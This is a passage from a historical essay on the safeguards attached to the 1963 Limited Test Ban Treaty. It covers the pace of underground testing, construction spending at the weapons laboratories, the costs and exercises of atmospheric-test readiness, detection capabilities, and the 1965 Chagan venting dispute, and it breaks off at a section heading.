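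The published record omits the number of tests the AEC planned for the year. Seaborg called that number an upper limit and thought it was more than the laboratories would want to conduct. Bradbury said that Los Alamos would not test without adequately analyzing earlier tests. Foster explained that each test gave new information, which solved some problems and raised others, so the laboratories kept changing their schedules. The subcommittee's chairman, Chet Holifield, doubted that they would reach the planned number. The need to learn from one test before designing the next thus limited the pace at least as much as money did.

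Skilled staff were also in short supply. Foster told the subcommittee that Livermore had to balance underground tests against preparations for atmospheric ones. Sandia had already moved 68 people from other work to prepare for atmospheric tests and expected to move at least 68 more. Its president, S. P. Schwartz, said that hiring would not help much in the short run, because the preparations required experienced people and new hires could only fill the jobs those people left. Safeguard A would, over several years, train the people Safeguard C depended on, but in any given year both needed the same staff.

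### Buildings as a reason to stay

The construction bill covered 12 projects costing $17.9 million in total. Five were at Livermore ($8.8 million), three at Sandia ($4.8 million), three at Los Alamos ($3.7 million) and one at the Nevada test site ($0.6 million). The most expensive was a $5.9 million radiochemistry building, and the list also included a larger cafeteria, an extension to a craft shop and a library for classified reports.

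The first project on the list was a laboratory at Los Alamos for protecting staff from radiation and toxic chemicals. Hosmer asked why a building that the government had turned down before was suddenly essential to weapons work. General Betts replied that the nation had consciously decided to upgrade the laboratories and show their staff that "weapons work is still important to this country". Hosmer then asked whether the purpose was at least partly psychological, to give top scientists "eyeball evidence" that something was going on, and Betts agreed that it partly was.

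Some members were uneasy with that answer. Thomas Morris, whose state of New Mexico would get the building, hoped Congress was not putting it up just to please somebody. Bradbury insisted the laboratory needed it for technical reasons. He also doubted that buildings could make people happy, since those who got one would think it should have been bigger and those who did not would be disappointed.

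Foster discussed the problem of keeping staff in more detail. The average age of Livermore's scientists with doctorates was under 40, and outside employers were keen to hire them. He thought the laboratory could keep them by building up non-weapons research in physics, chemistry and engineering that would interest them. He also wanted a steady supply of replacements. Livermore ran summer programmes for professors and their graduate students, and the University of California had just opened a department of applied science that used the laboratory's classrooms and staff. The department, chaired by Edward Teller, had about 85 students in its first term.

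The AEC had approved the plan for the department in early June, before Khrushchev offered a limited ban, so Safeguard B was not the reason for it. Livermore was not yet having trouble recruiting. It had hired more people with doctorates in the past year than in any other, although Foster did not know how the next year would go "under these new conditions". The laboratories feared losing scientists, and Congress was paying to prevent that, but no witness gave figures for how many were leaving or had threatened to leave.

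### Old requests under a new name

John Anderson, a Republican from Illinois, asked whether the AEC was "just resurrecting things" to take advantage of the treaty. Betts said the health laboratory could stand on its own merits, and Seaborg added that projects often took several years to reach the top of the priority list.

The AEC's written answers to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy partly confirm Anderson's suspicion. The laboratories had requested four of the 12 projects in the original budget for the same year, and the Nevada test site had requested part of a fifth. The AEC had cut the cafeteria, the craft shop, the library and a communications building. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed spending requests for the president, had cut the health laboratory because its staff already had somewhere to work, though it was crowded. Together these items cost about $2.9 million, roughly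 a sixth of the bill.

This was almost inevitable, because the AEC asked the laboratories for their construction needs on 22 August and had their answers by the next day. The laboratories could only send plans they already had. In seven of the 12 justifications, including the library's, the AEC used almost the same sentence to link the building to readiness to resume atmospheric tests at short notice.

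A building that an official had rejected earlier could still be useful, and there was a strong technical case for some of the others. Underground tests had increased the demand for radiochemistry, in which scientists work out a bomb's yield and behaviour from samples of its debris. In atmospheric tests they could combine this with other measurements, but underground those measurements required expensive space for instruments, and the debris samples were harder to handle. Livermore's radiochemists were working in two buildings and five trailers.

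Officials also showed some restraint in using the safeguards to justify spending. The Bureau of the Budget rejected a $4.75 million biomedical laboratory at Livermore because its main purpose had little to do with the safeguards. When Hosmer asked Schwartz whether Sandia needed a new test track now to keep its best scientists, Schwartz said no, and Hosmer dropped the matter.

The larger problem was that almost any laboratory improvement could satisfy a promise of "modern facilities". Taylor's criteria did not require figures on resignations, unfilled posts or the experience of test crews, which would have shown more directly whether the laboratories were keeping the people they needed.

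### How many tests

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) is the official list of American tests, and two Russian ministries published the Soviet list in 1996. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* shows both countries' yearly totals side by side.

| Year | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
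| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 |
| 1969 | 46 | 19 |
| 1970 | 39 | 16 |

From 1951 to 1958 the United States averaged about 24 tests a year and the Soviet Union about 10. From 1964 to 1970 the averages were about 45 and 16. Each country carried out roughly two-thirds of its tests after 1963.

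These totals count tests, and one test can include several explosions. Both governments count underground explosions as a single test if they occur within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across. According to *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, the 715 Soviet tests involved 969 explosions. The 1,054 American tests, which include 24 joint tests with Britain, involved 1,149. The Soviet figures also include 156 tests for civil purposes, such as digging reservoirs and hollowing out underground storage, or for developing the devices used in them. Excluding these, the Soviet Union carried out about 340 tests after the treaty.

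But the explosions became smaller. NRDC puts the combined yield of all Soviet tests at 285 megatons, of which 220 came in 1961 and 1962 and 38 after 1963. The average yield of a Soviet test thus fell from about 1.1 megatons before the treaty to less than 80 kilotons after it. American tests after 1963 also totaled about 38 megatons.

### What could move underground

Designers could still learn a great deal from smaller explosions. In a hydrogen bomb, a relatively small fission explosion, the primary, sets off a much larger second stage. If the primary works as intended, designers can work out much of the rest from calculations and reduced-yield tests. McNamara told senators that underground tests at lower yields could check designs of ten megatons or more. According to NRDC, 453 of the 715 Soviet tests were below 20 kilotons, a proportion similar to that of American and French tests. NRDC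 infers that many of those smaller Soviet tests were tests of primaries.

The largest weapons could not be tested underground at full yield. Betts thought that Pahute Mesa, a remote part of the Nevada site, could take explosions of up to a megaton, but he expected people in Las Vegas to feel them. After one recent test, people on the upper floors of an unfinished building in the city had felt it sway.

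Only some tests of weapons effects moved underground. Engineers could place a component near an underground explosion and see how it withstood the radiation and shock, and Sandia was developing ways to simulate other conditions of a nuclear attack. But engineers could not use underground explosions to learn how a high-altitude burst would disturb radar and radio over a wide area, or to test a complete missile in flight or a full-size base under blast.

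The best-known claim for what underground testing achieved comes from a 1971 assessment by Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Walske wrote that the tests since 1963 had given the United States fairly reliable knowledge of how vulnerable its missiles were to nuclear explosions during launch and re-entry. Without the tests, he thought, American missiles would have been "at best" a fraction as effective against defended targets as the new multiple-warhead missiles, the submarine-launched Poseidon and the land-based Minuteman III. He also believed that an effective American missile defence would most likely have been impossible without the tests.

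If Walske was right, underground testing had dealt with much of what worried Stennis about missiles and missile defence in 1963. But Walske was partly responsible for the programme he was defending, and the passage gives no test results that an outsider could check. He also compared underground testing with no testing at all, so his account is little help in judging what the country lost by giving up atmospheric tests, though it does suggest what a complete ban in 1963 might have prevented.

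### Wiesner and York's case for a full ban

Some people feared in 1963 that Safeguard A would make underground testing routine and delay a complete ban. A year after the treaty took effect, they gained two expert allies: Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, who had been Livermore's first director and then the Pentagon's chief scientist. *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), their article for Scientific American, argued that further tests of any kind would add little to American security.

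Part of their case rested on the arithmetic of a missile attack. Against a city or an ordinary military base, every warhead in the arsenal was already powerful enough, so success depended on whether a missile arrived. If each missile has a probability *r* of working and an attacker fires *N* of them, the chance of destroying the target is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^N

If two missiles each work 80 per cent of the time, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one will work. The formula does not include yield.

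Yield matters against a hardened target such as a missile silo, where the radius of damage must be large compared with the distance by which missiles typically miss. But the radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so doubling it takes a bomb eight times as powerful. Halving the miss distance helps just as much. Wiesner and York concluded that the military would gain more from additional missiles, better reliability and better accuracy than from better bombs. Of these, only better bombs required nuclear tests.

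They applied similar reasoning to weapons effects. Planners already had some data on every important effect, and they were far more uncertain about the number, accuracy and targets of Soviet missiles than about anything more tests could resolve. Engineers could build in extra protection where doubts remained.

Wiesner and York expected underground tests to bring somewhat cheaper weapons, a wider choice of tactical weapons and modest gains in yield for a given weight. They thought the best argument for the programme was that it kept the laboratories intact and ready "for a full-scale resumption of the arms race", which was almost exactly the purpose of Safeguard B. They preferred a complete ban because the inspections it needed would set precedents and build the trust required for disarmament. Both superpowers, they wrote, had steadily gained military power while losing security, and no technical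 advance could change that.

The article appeared shortly before the 1964 presidential election. Goldwater was accusing the administration of neglecting new weapons, and Wiesner was helping to lead a group of scientists who supported President Johnson. This is a reason to read the article partly as advocacy, although its formulas do not depend on the outcome of the election.

Walske's account suggests that Wiesner and York underestimated what underground tests could do. They treated better bombs and larger numbers as separate ways to strengthen an attack, but a lighter warhead lets one missile carry several, which increases the number of warheads without adding missiles. Minuteman III carried three warheads and Poseidon usually ten. This also strengthened their political argument, because underground testing helped the United States multiply its warheads, the kind of competition they had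 hoped a complete ban would slow.

### The reply, and what the counts can show about cause

Defenders of the safeguards reply that there would have been no treaty without them. This is plausible mainly because the Joint Chiefs might otherwise have opposed it. A complete ban was not available in 1963, so the likely alternative to the limited ban was more testing in the atmosphere. Wiesner and York estimated that the accumulated explosive power of atmospheric tests had been doubling every three years.

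The reply is a better justification for promising some underground testing than for testing as fast as the laboratories could manage. The Chiefs had asked for an "aggressive" programme, but they did not withdraw their support when Kennedy promised a vigorous and diligent one. There was evidently some room to bargain over the wording, although nobody in the administration seems to have tried to find out how much.

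The test counts do not show that Safeguard A raised the American rate of testing. The United States had already carried out 47 tests in 1963, almost all underground, and averaged 45 a year for the rest of the decade. The large increase came in 1961 and 1962, after the moratorium collapsed. The safeguard may have kept the rate from falling, since the AEC had planned to spend a third less on underground testing before the treaty. But the AEC made that plan while an atmospheric series was still in prospect, so it is weak evidence of what the AEC would have done under a ban without safeguards.

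The Soviet Union moved its testing underground after the treaty, although its leaders had no Senate to win over and made no promise like Safeguard A. The Russian summary tables, which the Nuclear Weapon Archive website reproduces, list 496 underground tests and 219 in other environments. The Soviet Union had carried out 221 tests by the end of 1962, so only two of those can have been underground. The other 494 underground tests came after the treaty. Banning tests everywhere else was enough to send the Soviet programme underground, and it would probably have kept the American programme there too.

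American testing also slowed while the promise stayed in place. From 1971 to 1990 the United States averaged about 18 tests a year, well under half its rate in the late 1960s. Later governments evidently did not take "vigorous" to mean a fixed number of tests. Budgets, technical needs and later treaties could all have affected the rate.

The counts cannot show whether Safeguard A delayed a complete ban. The United States went on testing until 1992, and the CTBT did not open for signature until 1996. But the dispute over inspections began before the safeguards and could have blocked a wider treaty even if the safeguards had not existed. To prove the critics right, a historian would need to find a case in which officials rejected a complete ban because the laboratories needed to keep testing.

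In his letter, Kennedy promised to continue underground tests until a wider treaty became possible, and he set no date for reviewing that promise. This gave supporters of testing one lasting advantage, since they only had to ask for the next year's budget to keep the tests going, while stopping them required a new treaty.

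## Building the capacity to resume: reaction times, bases and money

Underground testing kept bomb designers busy, but it did not need the bombers, islands and rockets that the United States had used for atmospheric tests. Safeguard C was a promise to keep these planes, sites and rockets in working order for tests that might never happen. Taylor's criteria, in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's record, set a target reaction time for each kind of test, counted from the decision to resume.

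| Kind of test | Target for the first test | Main needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof tests of weapons in the stockpile | About 2 months | An existing weapon, a bomber and aircraft to measure the explosion |
| Operational systems tests, which use the missile or aircraft that would carry the weapon in war | About 2 to 3 months | An existing weapon, its normal carrier and some measuring equipment |
| Development tests | About 3 months | A newly built device and more detailed measurements |
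| Effects tests | About 6 months | Rockets, launch pads, ships and many instruments around the explosion |

Taylor did not explain why the times differed, but the equipment needed for each kind of test accounts for most of it.

### Why some tests would take longer

Proof tests need the least preparation, and operational systems tests are nearly as simple to arrange. Holmes & Narver, the engineering contractor that planned the Pacific test sites, gave these tests low priority for new buildings. According to its *Facilities & Support Requirements Plan* (1969), construction schedules would not change to suit them, except on Midway Island, and testers could use another building if the planned one was unfinished.

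A development test needs a device that may exist only as a design. Gilpatric promised that the laboratories would keep working on devices that might one day need an atmospheric test, and would develop each one far enough that it could be finished in the time it took to organise the test. A development test also needs more instruments than a simple check of yield, because the designers want to know why the new device performed well or badly.

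Effects tests took longest to prepare because the explosion was only one part of the experiment. Holmes & Narver's list of measurements for a planned high-altitude series, code-named Mighty Sky, included the effects of X-rays, the electromagnetic pulse, the movement of debris and the passage of radar signals through a fireball. Engineers had to position instruments for each measurement, in some cases on rockets, and use another rocket to carry the bomb.

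Rocket failures could also delay testing. During the 1962 tests, malfunctions put the Thor missile out of action for four months. *Genesis of the Readiness Program*, an exhibit by Sandia's archives, describes how Sandia engineers worked around the clock for two months to design, build and fire a replacement. McNamara told senators in August 1963 that readiness for effects tests was the hardest kind to maintain, and that the government would need about a year to reach it.

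Seaborg told the subcommittee that each target applied only to the first test of its kind and that others would take longer. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970), the national readiness programme of October 1968 listed tests running from two to 24 months after the order. A government that met every target could therefore start a series quickly, but it could not match the pace of the Soviet tests of 1961.

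The planners also counted reaction time from a late starting point. Holmes & Narver defined "GO" as the date on which the president authorised testing, with the highest priority, in the banned environments. A building marked "GO+30" had to be available 30 days later. The time the government spent detecting a Soviet test, arguing about the evidence and choosing a response came before GO and was not counted. In 1962 the first atmospheric shot came within two months of Kennedy's authorisation, but only because preparations had begun four months before he gave it. Safeguard C was meant to get most of that work done in advance.

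### An island, three aircraft and a small staff

Taylor's criteria allowed the government to keep resources ready or to have them "earmarked", a choice that saved a great deal of money. The Air Force could lend aircraft for collecting samples, watching the weather and other support, and the Navy could lend ships. Only specialised equipment and sites had to be prepared beforehand. But the borrowed ships and aircraft had other jobs, so the reaction times depended on whether the services would release them when the order came.

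The main site was Johnston Island, about 700 nautical miles from Honolulu. The United States had launched nuclear-armed missiles from there since 1958. It was American territory, so Washington would not have to ask Britain for permission, as it had for Christmas Island in 1962. But the island was small. Kennedy told reporters on 20 August 1963 that two dredges were at work there and that the government was building piers. The plans included rocket launch pads, assembly areas and a base for several kinds of aircraft.

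Hawaii provided more room. Crews could load bombers at Barbers Point, a naval air station on Oahu, and launch measuring rockets from Kauai. By 1969 Holmes & Narver's plan included location codes for about 30 more distant places, from the Aleutian Islands to New Zealand, but did not call for construction at all of them.

For most proof and development tests, the government planned to work from the air. In 1963 the Air Force and the three weapons laboratories began fitting instruments into three NC-135 jets, versions of the Boeing 707. A mission commander sat at a console while technicians watched the measuring systems. Each aircraft could fly to the best position for each explosion, and the testers would not have to build new instrument stations on an island.

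A B-52 bomber would drop the nuclear device inside a test vehicle, a bomb-shaped casing with its own arming and fuzing systems. Sandia could adapt the casing to devices of various sizes and shapes. Smaller companion vehicles would send measurements by radio to the NC-135s, and sampling aircraft would collect debris for the radiochemists. This system was the main reason two or three months was a realistic target for tests that did not need a rocket.

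The government also had to keep a testing organisation together. Earlier Pacific tests had depended on joint task forces, temporary commands that combined the armed services with the scientists. *Nuclear Testing and the Joint Task Force System*, a Los Alamos report, credits them with making eight test operations possible by moving people and equipment across thousands of miles of ocean. But when General Alfred Starbird took command of Joint Task Force 8 for the 1962 series, most of the people who knew atmospheric testing had moved to other jobs and he had to recall them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

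Gilpatric promised to keep the nucleus of a task force, somewhat larger than the standby unit that existed in August 1963. Its members would plan the operation and provide a structure for the hundreds or thousands of people who would join them after an order to test. Joint Task Force 8 continued to exist and ran the readiness exercises.

### What it cost

The AEC expected to spend about $121 million on Safeguard C over roughly 20 months, from fiscal 1963 to fiscal 1965. Seaborg divided the total into four parts and gave a separate figure for the Defense Department's construction.

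| Part of the programme | Cost ($ million) | What the money bought |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 18 | Modified high-speed aircraft with measuring equipment |
| AEC construction | 22 | Facilities on Johnston Island and in the Hawaiian area |
| Atmospheric development tests | 28 | New and stockpiled equipment, and periodic air exercises |
| High-altitude and effects tests | 53 | Instruments, stockpiled rockets and a limited ability to test hardened weapons |
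| **AEC total** | **121** | |
| Defense Department construction | 42 | Mostly dredging and filling to enlarge Johnston Island |
| **Total** | **163** | |

The tests with the longest reaction time were also the most expensive to prepare for. Judging by the AEC's more detailed table, the $53 million consisted of $37.3 million for high-altitude tests, $11.5 million for special effects tests and $4.4 million for maintenance and operations. Much of the work on Johnston Island was also for these tests, since proof and development tests from aircraft did not need launch pads. Six months was therefore a compromise, because a shorter target for effects tests would presumably have required more finished buildings, more rockets in storage and more staff on permanent standby.

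Most of the spending on the build-up came in fiscal 1964. The AEC raised its readiness budget for that year from $6 million to $73.2 million, about 9 per cent of its revised operating budget for weapons. The increase was larger than the one for underground tests. Seaborg expected that maintaining readiness after the build-up would cost $20 million to $25 million a year. At that rate, every five or six years of maintenance would cost as much as the build-up.

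The estimates of holding costs were tentative and depended on decisions nobody had yet made. Hosmer wanted to know how much duplicate equipment the country would need in an emergency. Seaborg added that the AEC would have to replace equipment as it became obsolete. Instruments stored for ten years might still work but be useless for measuring a new kind of warhead. Readiness also took experienced engineers away from underground tests, and the budget did not list that cost separately.

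Some of the $121 million was not really a consequence of the treaty. The AEC told the committee that its long-term preparations for another atmospheric series, begun before the ban, would serve equally well for readiness. The programme to modify aircraft began in fiscal 1963. The AEC asked its laboratories for readiness plans and cost estimates on 23 and 25 July, while the negotiators in Moscow were finishing the text. Without a treaty, the government would have spent much of the money anyway and got test results in return. The holding costs did result from the treaty, because a country that kept testing in the atmosphere would not have paid them.

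The $163 million was also incomplete, because it included the Defense Department's construction on Johnston Island but not its task force, ships, aircraft or exercises. When the committee asked for the department's full costs, the AEC said it could not provide them. On 19 November the AEC's general manager wrote that the department was still reviewing its plans and would send the figures to Congress itself. By then Congress was already considering the AEC's share of the costs, but it had not seen the rest of the department's.

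### Hosmer's billion dollars

Hosmer estimated at the October hearing that the government would need about $1 billion for buildings and equipment for all four safeguards together, and then $250 million a year to keep everything ready. He gave no breakdown.

The known capital costs were far lower. The $17.9 million for laboratory buildings and the $163 million for readiness total about $181 million. Monitoring under Safeguard D, construction in Nevada and the Defense Department's other work would have had to account for the remaining $800 million or so. This is possible, since a worldwide detection network with satellites was expensive, but Hosmer may also have guessed high to get his colleagues' attention.

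Hosmer's annual figure was closer to what the AEC was planning. The AEC would spend about $155 million a year, made up of $130.6 million for underground testing and up to $25 million in holding costs. That would leave $95 million of Hosmer's estimate for monitoring and the Defense Department. On either set of figures, Safeguard C would be expensive to build but fairly cheap to maintain, and Safeguard A would cost several times as much each year as maintaining Safeguard C.

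Besides money, Hosmer complained that he did not know who was in overall charge. The AEC would supply the nuclear devices and many of the instruments, while the Defense Department would supply the island, the bombers and the ships. A delay at either agency could make the other's preparations useless. Seaborg assured the subcommittee that the two agencies were cooperating fully and that they agreed on the target dates. Hosmer still wanted a longer hearing at which both agencies would answer questions together.

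In September 1965 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) agreed on how to divide much of the work, and the AEC summarised the agreement in its 1970 directive. The Defense Department took responsibility for transport, aircraft, ships, long-distance communications, weather data and safety on the test sites. The AEC took responsibility for assembling, arming and firing the devices in most tests, for measuring yields and for protecting the public outside the sites. The department would run the support facilities on Johnston Island, and the two would share most of those in Hawaii.

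This made clear who had to do each job, but there was still no single commander over both agencies, which had bothered Hosmer. Even a new building could involve two chains of approval. According to Holmes & Narver, the laboratories sent their requests to the AEC's Nevada office, while military users first needed approval from the Defense Department's atomic support agency and then went to Joint Task Force 8. The contractor combined the approved requests into a three-volume plan known as the Gray Book, which gave the agencies something close to the common plan Taylor had asked for.

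### Ready by 1965

The first full exercise took place in October 1964, a year after the treaty came into force. A month earlier, the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Tests* had reported that the two agencies would hold a "dry run" near Johnston Island to find out how fast they could resume atmospheric testing. The agencies had been considering how to resume within two or three months.

In its annual report for 1964, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) told Congress that the exercise, the completion of necessary construction in the Pacific and the stocking of materials showed that the country was ready to resume. This claim was probably a little early, because some of the equipment can hardly have been in place by October. The AEC had planned to spend $44.1 million, more than a third of its programme, in the fiscal year that began in July 1964, including $16.2 million for high-altitude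 tests.

The AEC gave its own planners a more precise account in the 1970 directive. According to that account, the country achieved readiness for air drops and "some missile launches" in 1965, then maintained and exercised that readiness on the assumption that tests would start two months after GO. If so, the programme met its target for proof tests within about two years of the treaty and may have beaten the three-month target for development tests. The claim did not cover the full range of effects tests, which had been the most expensive part of the plan and the main reason for enlarging Johnston Island.

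The government repeated the exercises every year until 1968, and the cuts of 1969 ended them. The late 1965 exercise was code-named Roundup. A classification officer at Livermore described the plans in the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's *Operation Roundup* (1965), a memorandum on what staff could say about the exercise in public. About 1,500 people would take part in Hawaii, on Johnston Island and over the ocean to the south. Two B-52s would drop dummy test devices, three NC-135s would practise measuring the explosions, and about 27 other aircraft would handle weather, sampling, rescue and similar tasks. The task force for the 1967 exercise, Paddlewheel, had 971 members, 170 of them from Sandia.

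Crews filled the dummies with devices that simulated some of the magnetic and radiation effects of a nuclear burst, to give the aircraft's instruments something to detect. In the exercises, crews had to assemble the test vehicles, load them into the bombers, drop them in the right place and collect data from several aircraft at once. One aim of Roundup was to judge whether the preparations were adequate to meet the government's readiness requirements.

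Sandia says the exercises validated the air-drop equipment, the procedures and the crews' skills. Sandia took part in them, and its favourable account gives no failure rates or measured reaction times. The exercises were also a poor check on how the system would respond to a surprise. Newspapers carried the dates of the 1964 exercise a month in advance, and the Livermore memorandum on Roundup replaced one dated 23 June 1965, nearly five months before the first planned drop. An exercise on a fixed date can show that a crew knows its job, but an unexpected order, given while the bombers and ships were busy elsewhere, would be a harder test of a two-month reaction time.

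The US government said publicly that it hoped never to need the capability and was practising only in case the treaty broke down. Soviet officials could therefore learn about American readiness without spying. This may have helped to discourage a sudden return to testing, but there is no direct evidence that it affected Soviet decisions.

### Chasing eclipses

Between exercises, the flying laboratories did scientific work. Twenty-seven Sandia employees observed a solar eclipse over the South Pacific on 30 May 1965. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Major Activities in the Atomic Energy Programs* (1966) included the expedition in its account of readiness for atmospheric tests. In late 1966, an NC-135 followed the moon's shadow off the coast of Brazil at 600 miles an hour. The scientists on board had three minutes and one second of total eclipse, compared with less than two minutes for an observer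 on the ground.

In March 1967 one aircraft flew from New Zealand while another flew from Alaska to observe auroras at opposite ends of the same magnetic field lines. The scientists found that the northern and southern lights looked like mirror images, with a two-second delay. Crews made similar expeditions in 1968 and 1970. The aircraft suited this research because they could fly above much of the dust and turbulence that hampered ground observatories.

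The research also resembled the work the crews would do in a nuclear test. An eclipse, like an explosion, happens at a set moment, whether or not the instruments are working. High-altitude explosions create artificial auroras, and Holmes & Narver listed auroral observations among the measurements for Mighty Sky. Sandia also used the results to study nuclear bursts and how satellites could detect them, which helped with Safeguard D.

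These flights partly answered Kennedy's doubt that good scientists would stay with a standby programme. The scientists on the NC-135s had real experiments with results they could use, and Sandia credits the flights with keeping crews ready by giving them interesting and challenging work. But observing eclipses and auroras mainly gave practice to the people who took measurements. The crews who assembled, loaded and dropped the test vehicles had only the annual exercises, and the device designers could test their work only underground.

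## Deciding when to resume: detection, violations and the right to withdraw

Under Safeguard C, crews might be able to drop a test weapon within about two months of the president's order, but the president also had to know when to give that order. For that, the Joint Chiefs relied on Safeguard D, which promised better monitoring and intelligence.

### What American instruments could detect

In a letter of August 1963, printed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Gilpatric wrote that the United States had "substantial capabilities" to detect and identify nuclear tests. These came from ordinary intelligence work and from the Atomic Energy Detection System, a worldwide network of instruments that military crews ran around the clock.

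The instruments used to detect a test depended on where it took place. Distant stations can record the pressure wave and radio pulse from an explosion in the air, and aircraft can collect its debris, which is the best evidence because it proves that the explosion was nuclear. The sound of an underwater explosion travels a long way, and seismographs also register the shock. An explosion far out in space sends no sound or debris to a ground station, so the best way to detect it is with a satellite that looks for its radiation. The United States launched its first two satellites for this purpose, called Vela, a week after the treaty took effect.

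Gilpatric gave no public figure for the smallest test the system could detect in any environment, and he put the proposed improvements in a classified annex. The State Department lists a top-secret table, dated the same day as his letter, of the tests the system could detect and identify "with 60–90% probability", so even in secret officials did not promise to catch every test.

That autumn, Senator John Pastore, the Joint Committee's chairman, led five colleagues on a tour of the stations, including some in Alaska and the Aleutian Islands. They examined acoustic, electromagnetic and seismic equipment. Pastore announced on 8 November that they had more confidence in the country's ability to detect a violation, but that improvements had to continue. Their detailed report was secret. The AEC's construction bill contained nothing for detection, which was mainly the Defense Department's job,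 and the published hearing record does not include the cost of detection.

McNamara did not think the system had to be perfect. He told senators that the Soviet Union could get "no major results" from secret tests in the banned environments without a high risk of discovery. The Soviets could legally check most of their designs underground, so cheating would be useful only for developing multimegaton weapons or studying effects that underground explosions could not reproduce. Cheating would probably not save money either, since hiding a test makes it harder and more expensive.

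This argument is strongest for the largest weapons, because the tests Moscow could learn most from were also the easiest to detect. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Bundy later supported improving the American ability to test very large weapons in the atmosphere if the treaty broke down. The argument is weaker for small tests of weapons effects, which Foster and Seaborg had thought Moscow might risk. In *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) replied to such worries that another power could not gain enough, even from undetected tests, to offset America's ability to retaliate.

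Gilpatric added that Soviet planners would "never be sure of the threshold for successful evasion". That uncertainty gave Washington a good reason to keep the system's limits secret. But secrecy also made it harder to convince other governments of a violation, as the Chiefs had pointed out in July.

### Grounds for resuming

The Chiefs and Kennedy gave different grounds for resuming atmospheric testing. Both named Soviet abrogation of the treaty, and Kennedy added Soviet violation. Only the Chiefs allowed for resuming tests that the United States considered essential even if the Soviet Union had complied with the treaty.

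Abrogation here means openly abandoning the treaty, as the Soviet Union did with the moratorium in 1961. A government that violates a treaty may still claim to comply with it and deny that anything has happened.

| Ground for resuming | Who named it | Legal route | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union abandons the treaty without notice | The Chiefs and Kennedy | Suspension in response to a serious breach | Probably none in an emergency |
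| The Soviet Union tests in violation of the treaty | Kennedy; the Chiefs' phrase about abrogating "any of its terms" may cover it | The same, if the breach is serious enough | Probably none in an emergency |
| The United States considers tests essential, without a Soviet breach | The Chiefs | The withdrawal clause | Three months |

The withdrawal clause could cover all of these situations, but it requires three months' notice. At a meeting on 21 July 1963, John McCone, the director of Central Intelligence, accepted a notice period of 60 to 90 days but wanted it to be short, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

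Kennedy's claim to a right to resume "forthwith" after a Soviet violation therefore needed a different legal basis, and the general law of treaties offers one. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is a guide to that law, although it came too late to govern the 1963 treaty directly. It allows a state to suspend a treaty after a "material" breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. When a treaty has many parties, a state can suspend its own obligations if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. A secret series of Soviet atmospheric tests would fit that description well. The convention also normally requires three months' notice of suspension, except in cases of special urgency.

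A slight breach would be a much weaker basis for suspending the treaty. Fallout from American tests would also land on dozens of countries that had kept their promises, and they could object that they were suffering for a Soviet violation.

The notice period would have caused the United States little delay. The president could have given notice and ordered preparations on the same day. Under the 1963 targets, only proof tests, and possibly operational systems tests, would have been ready before the notice period ended, by about a month at most.

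The president would have decided whether to resume testing. Gilpatric assured senators that if further decisions were needed, "the President will take them." The president could consult the Committee of Principals, a group of senior officials who dealt with arms control. Congress could ask questions and withhold money, but the safeguards gave it no vote on whether a violation had occurred. Kennedy did not specify in his letter how much evidence a president would need. The Chiefs had wanted "reasonable evidence" to be enough.

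### The explosion of 15 January 1965

The first serious case came 16 months after Kennedy's letter. On 15 January 1965 American seismographs picked up an underground explosion near Semipalatinsk, a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Four days later the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced that the explosion had vented, meaning radioactive material had escaped from the ground. It said that the amounts detected so far would not expose people to measurable doses, and that the State Department had asked Moscow for information.

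Physics Today's *Limited Test Ban Treaty signed* identifies the explosion as the Chagan test and notes that it caused fallout over Japan. Article I bans underground explosions that send any amount of debris across a border. On a literal reading, the Soviet test therefore violated the treaty and met Kennedy's condition for resuming testing "forthwith".

Some in Congress thought it was a deliberate violation. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper told McCone at a closed briefing on 4 February that he was certain of it. Warner (1965) recorded the remark in *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, and noted that McCone read out the government's proposed message, an aide-mémoire (a written but fairly informal diplomatic communication).

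Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, suggested that the venting might have been an accident. This is hard to accept in full, because the test, Chagan, was an experiment in digging a reservoir, and an explosion meant to throw earth out of a crater will release some radioactivity. Chagan's designers may still have hoped the debris would stay inside the Soviet Union.

Moscow also had a complaint. In a safety experiment that month, American engineers had deliberately run a nuclear reactor called Kiwi out of control until it destroyed itself. According to notes in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, Dobrynin delivered a protest on 22 January and remarked that both events "may have been accidents". Four days later he quoted the treaty's ban on "any other nuclear explosion" to Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat. Thompson replied that a reactor burning itself up was nothing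 like a nuclear explosion in the usual sense, but Dobrynin was clearly not persuaded.

In April Moscow protested again, this time about a test in Plowshare, the American programme of peaceful nuclear explosions. Seaborg thought the protest was a political move, perhaps in anticipation of talks about problems the two countries' peaceful programmes shared.

Washington went no further than diplomatic messages, although it was by then ready, or nearly ready, to test by air drop. A series of atmospheric tests would have made little sense as a response to a leak, because it would have put far more fallout into the air than Chagan did and freed Moscow to resume as well.

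Kennedy had said that the United States kept the right to resume testing after a violation, but he had not promised to use it. If he had promised to resume automatically, President Johnson would have had to break a pledge to the Senate or end the treaty over an amount of radioactivity that his own officials called harmless.

### Leaks and notes

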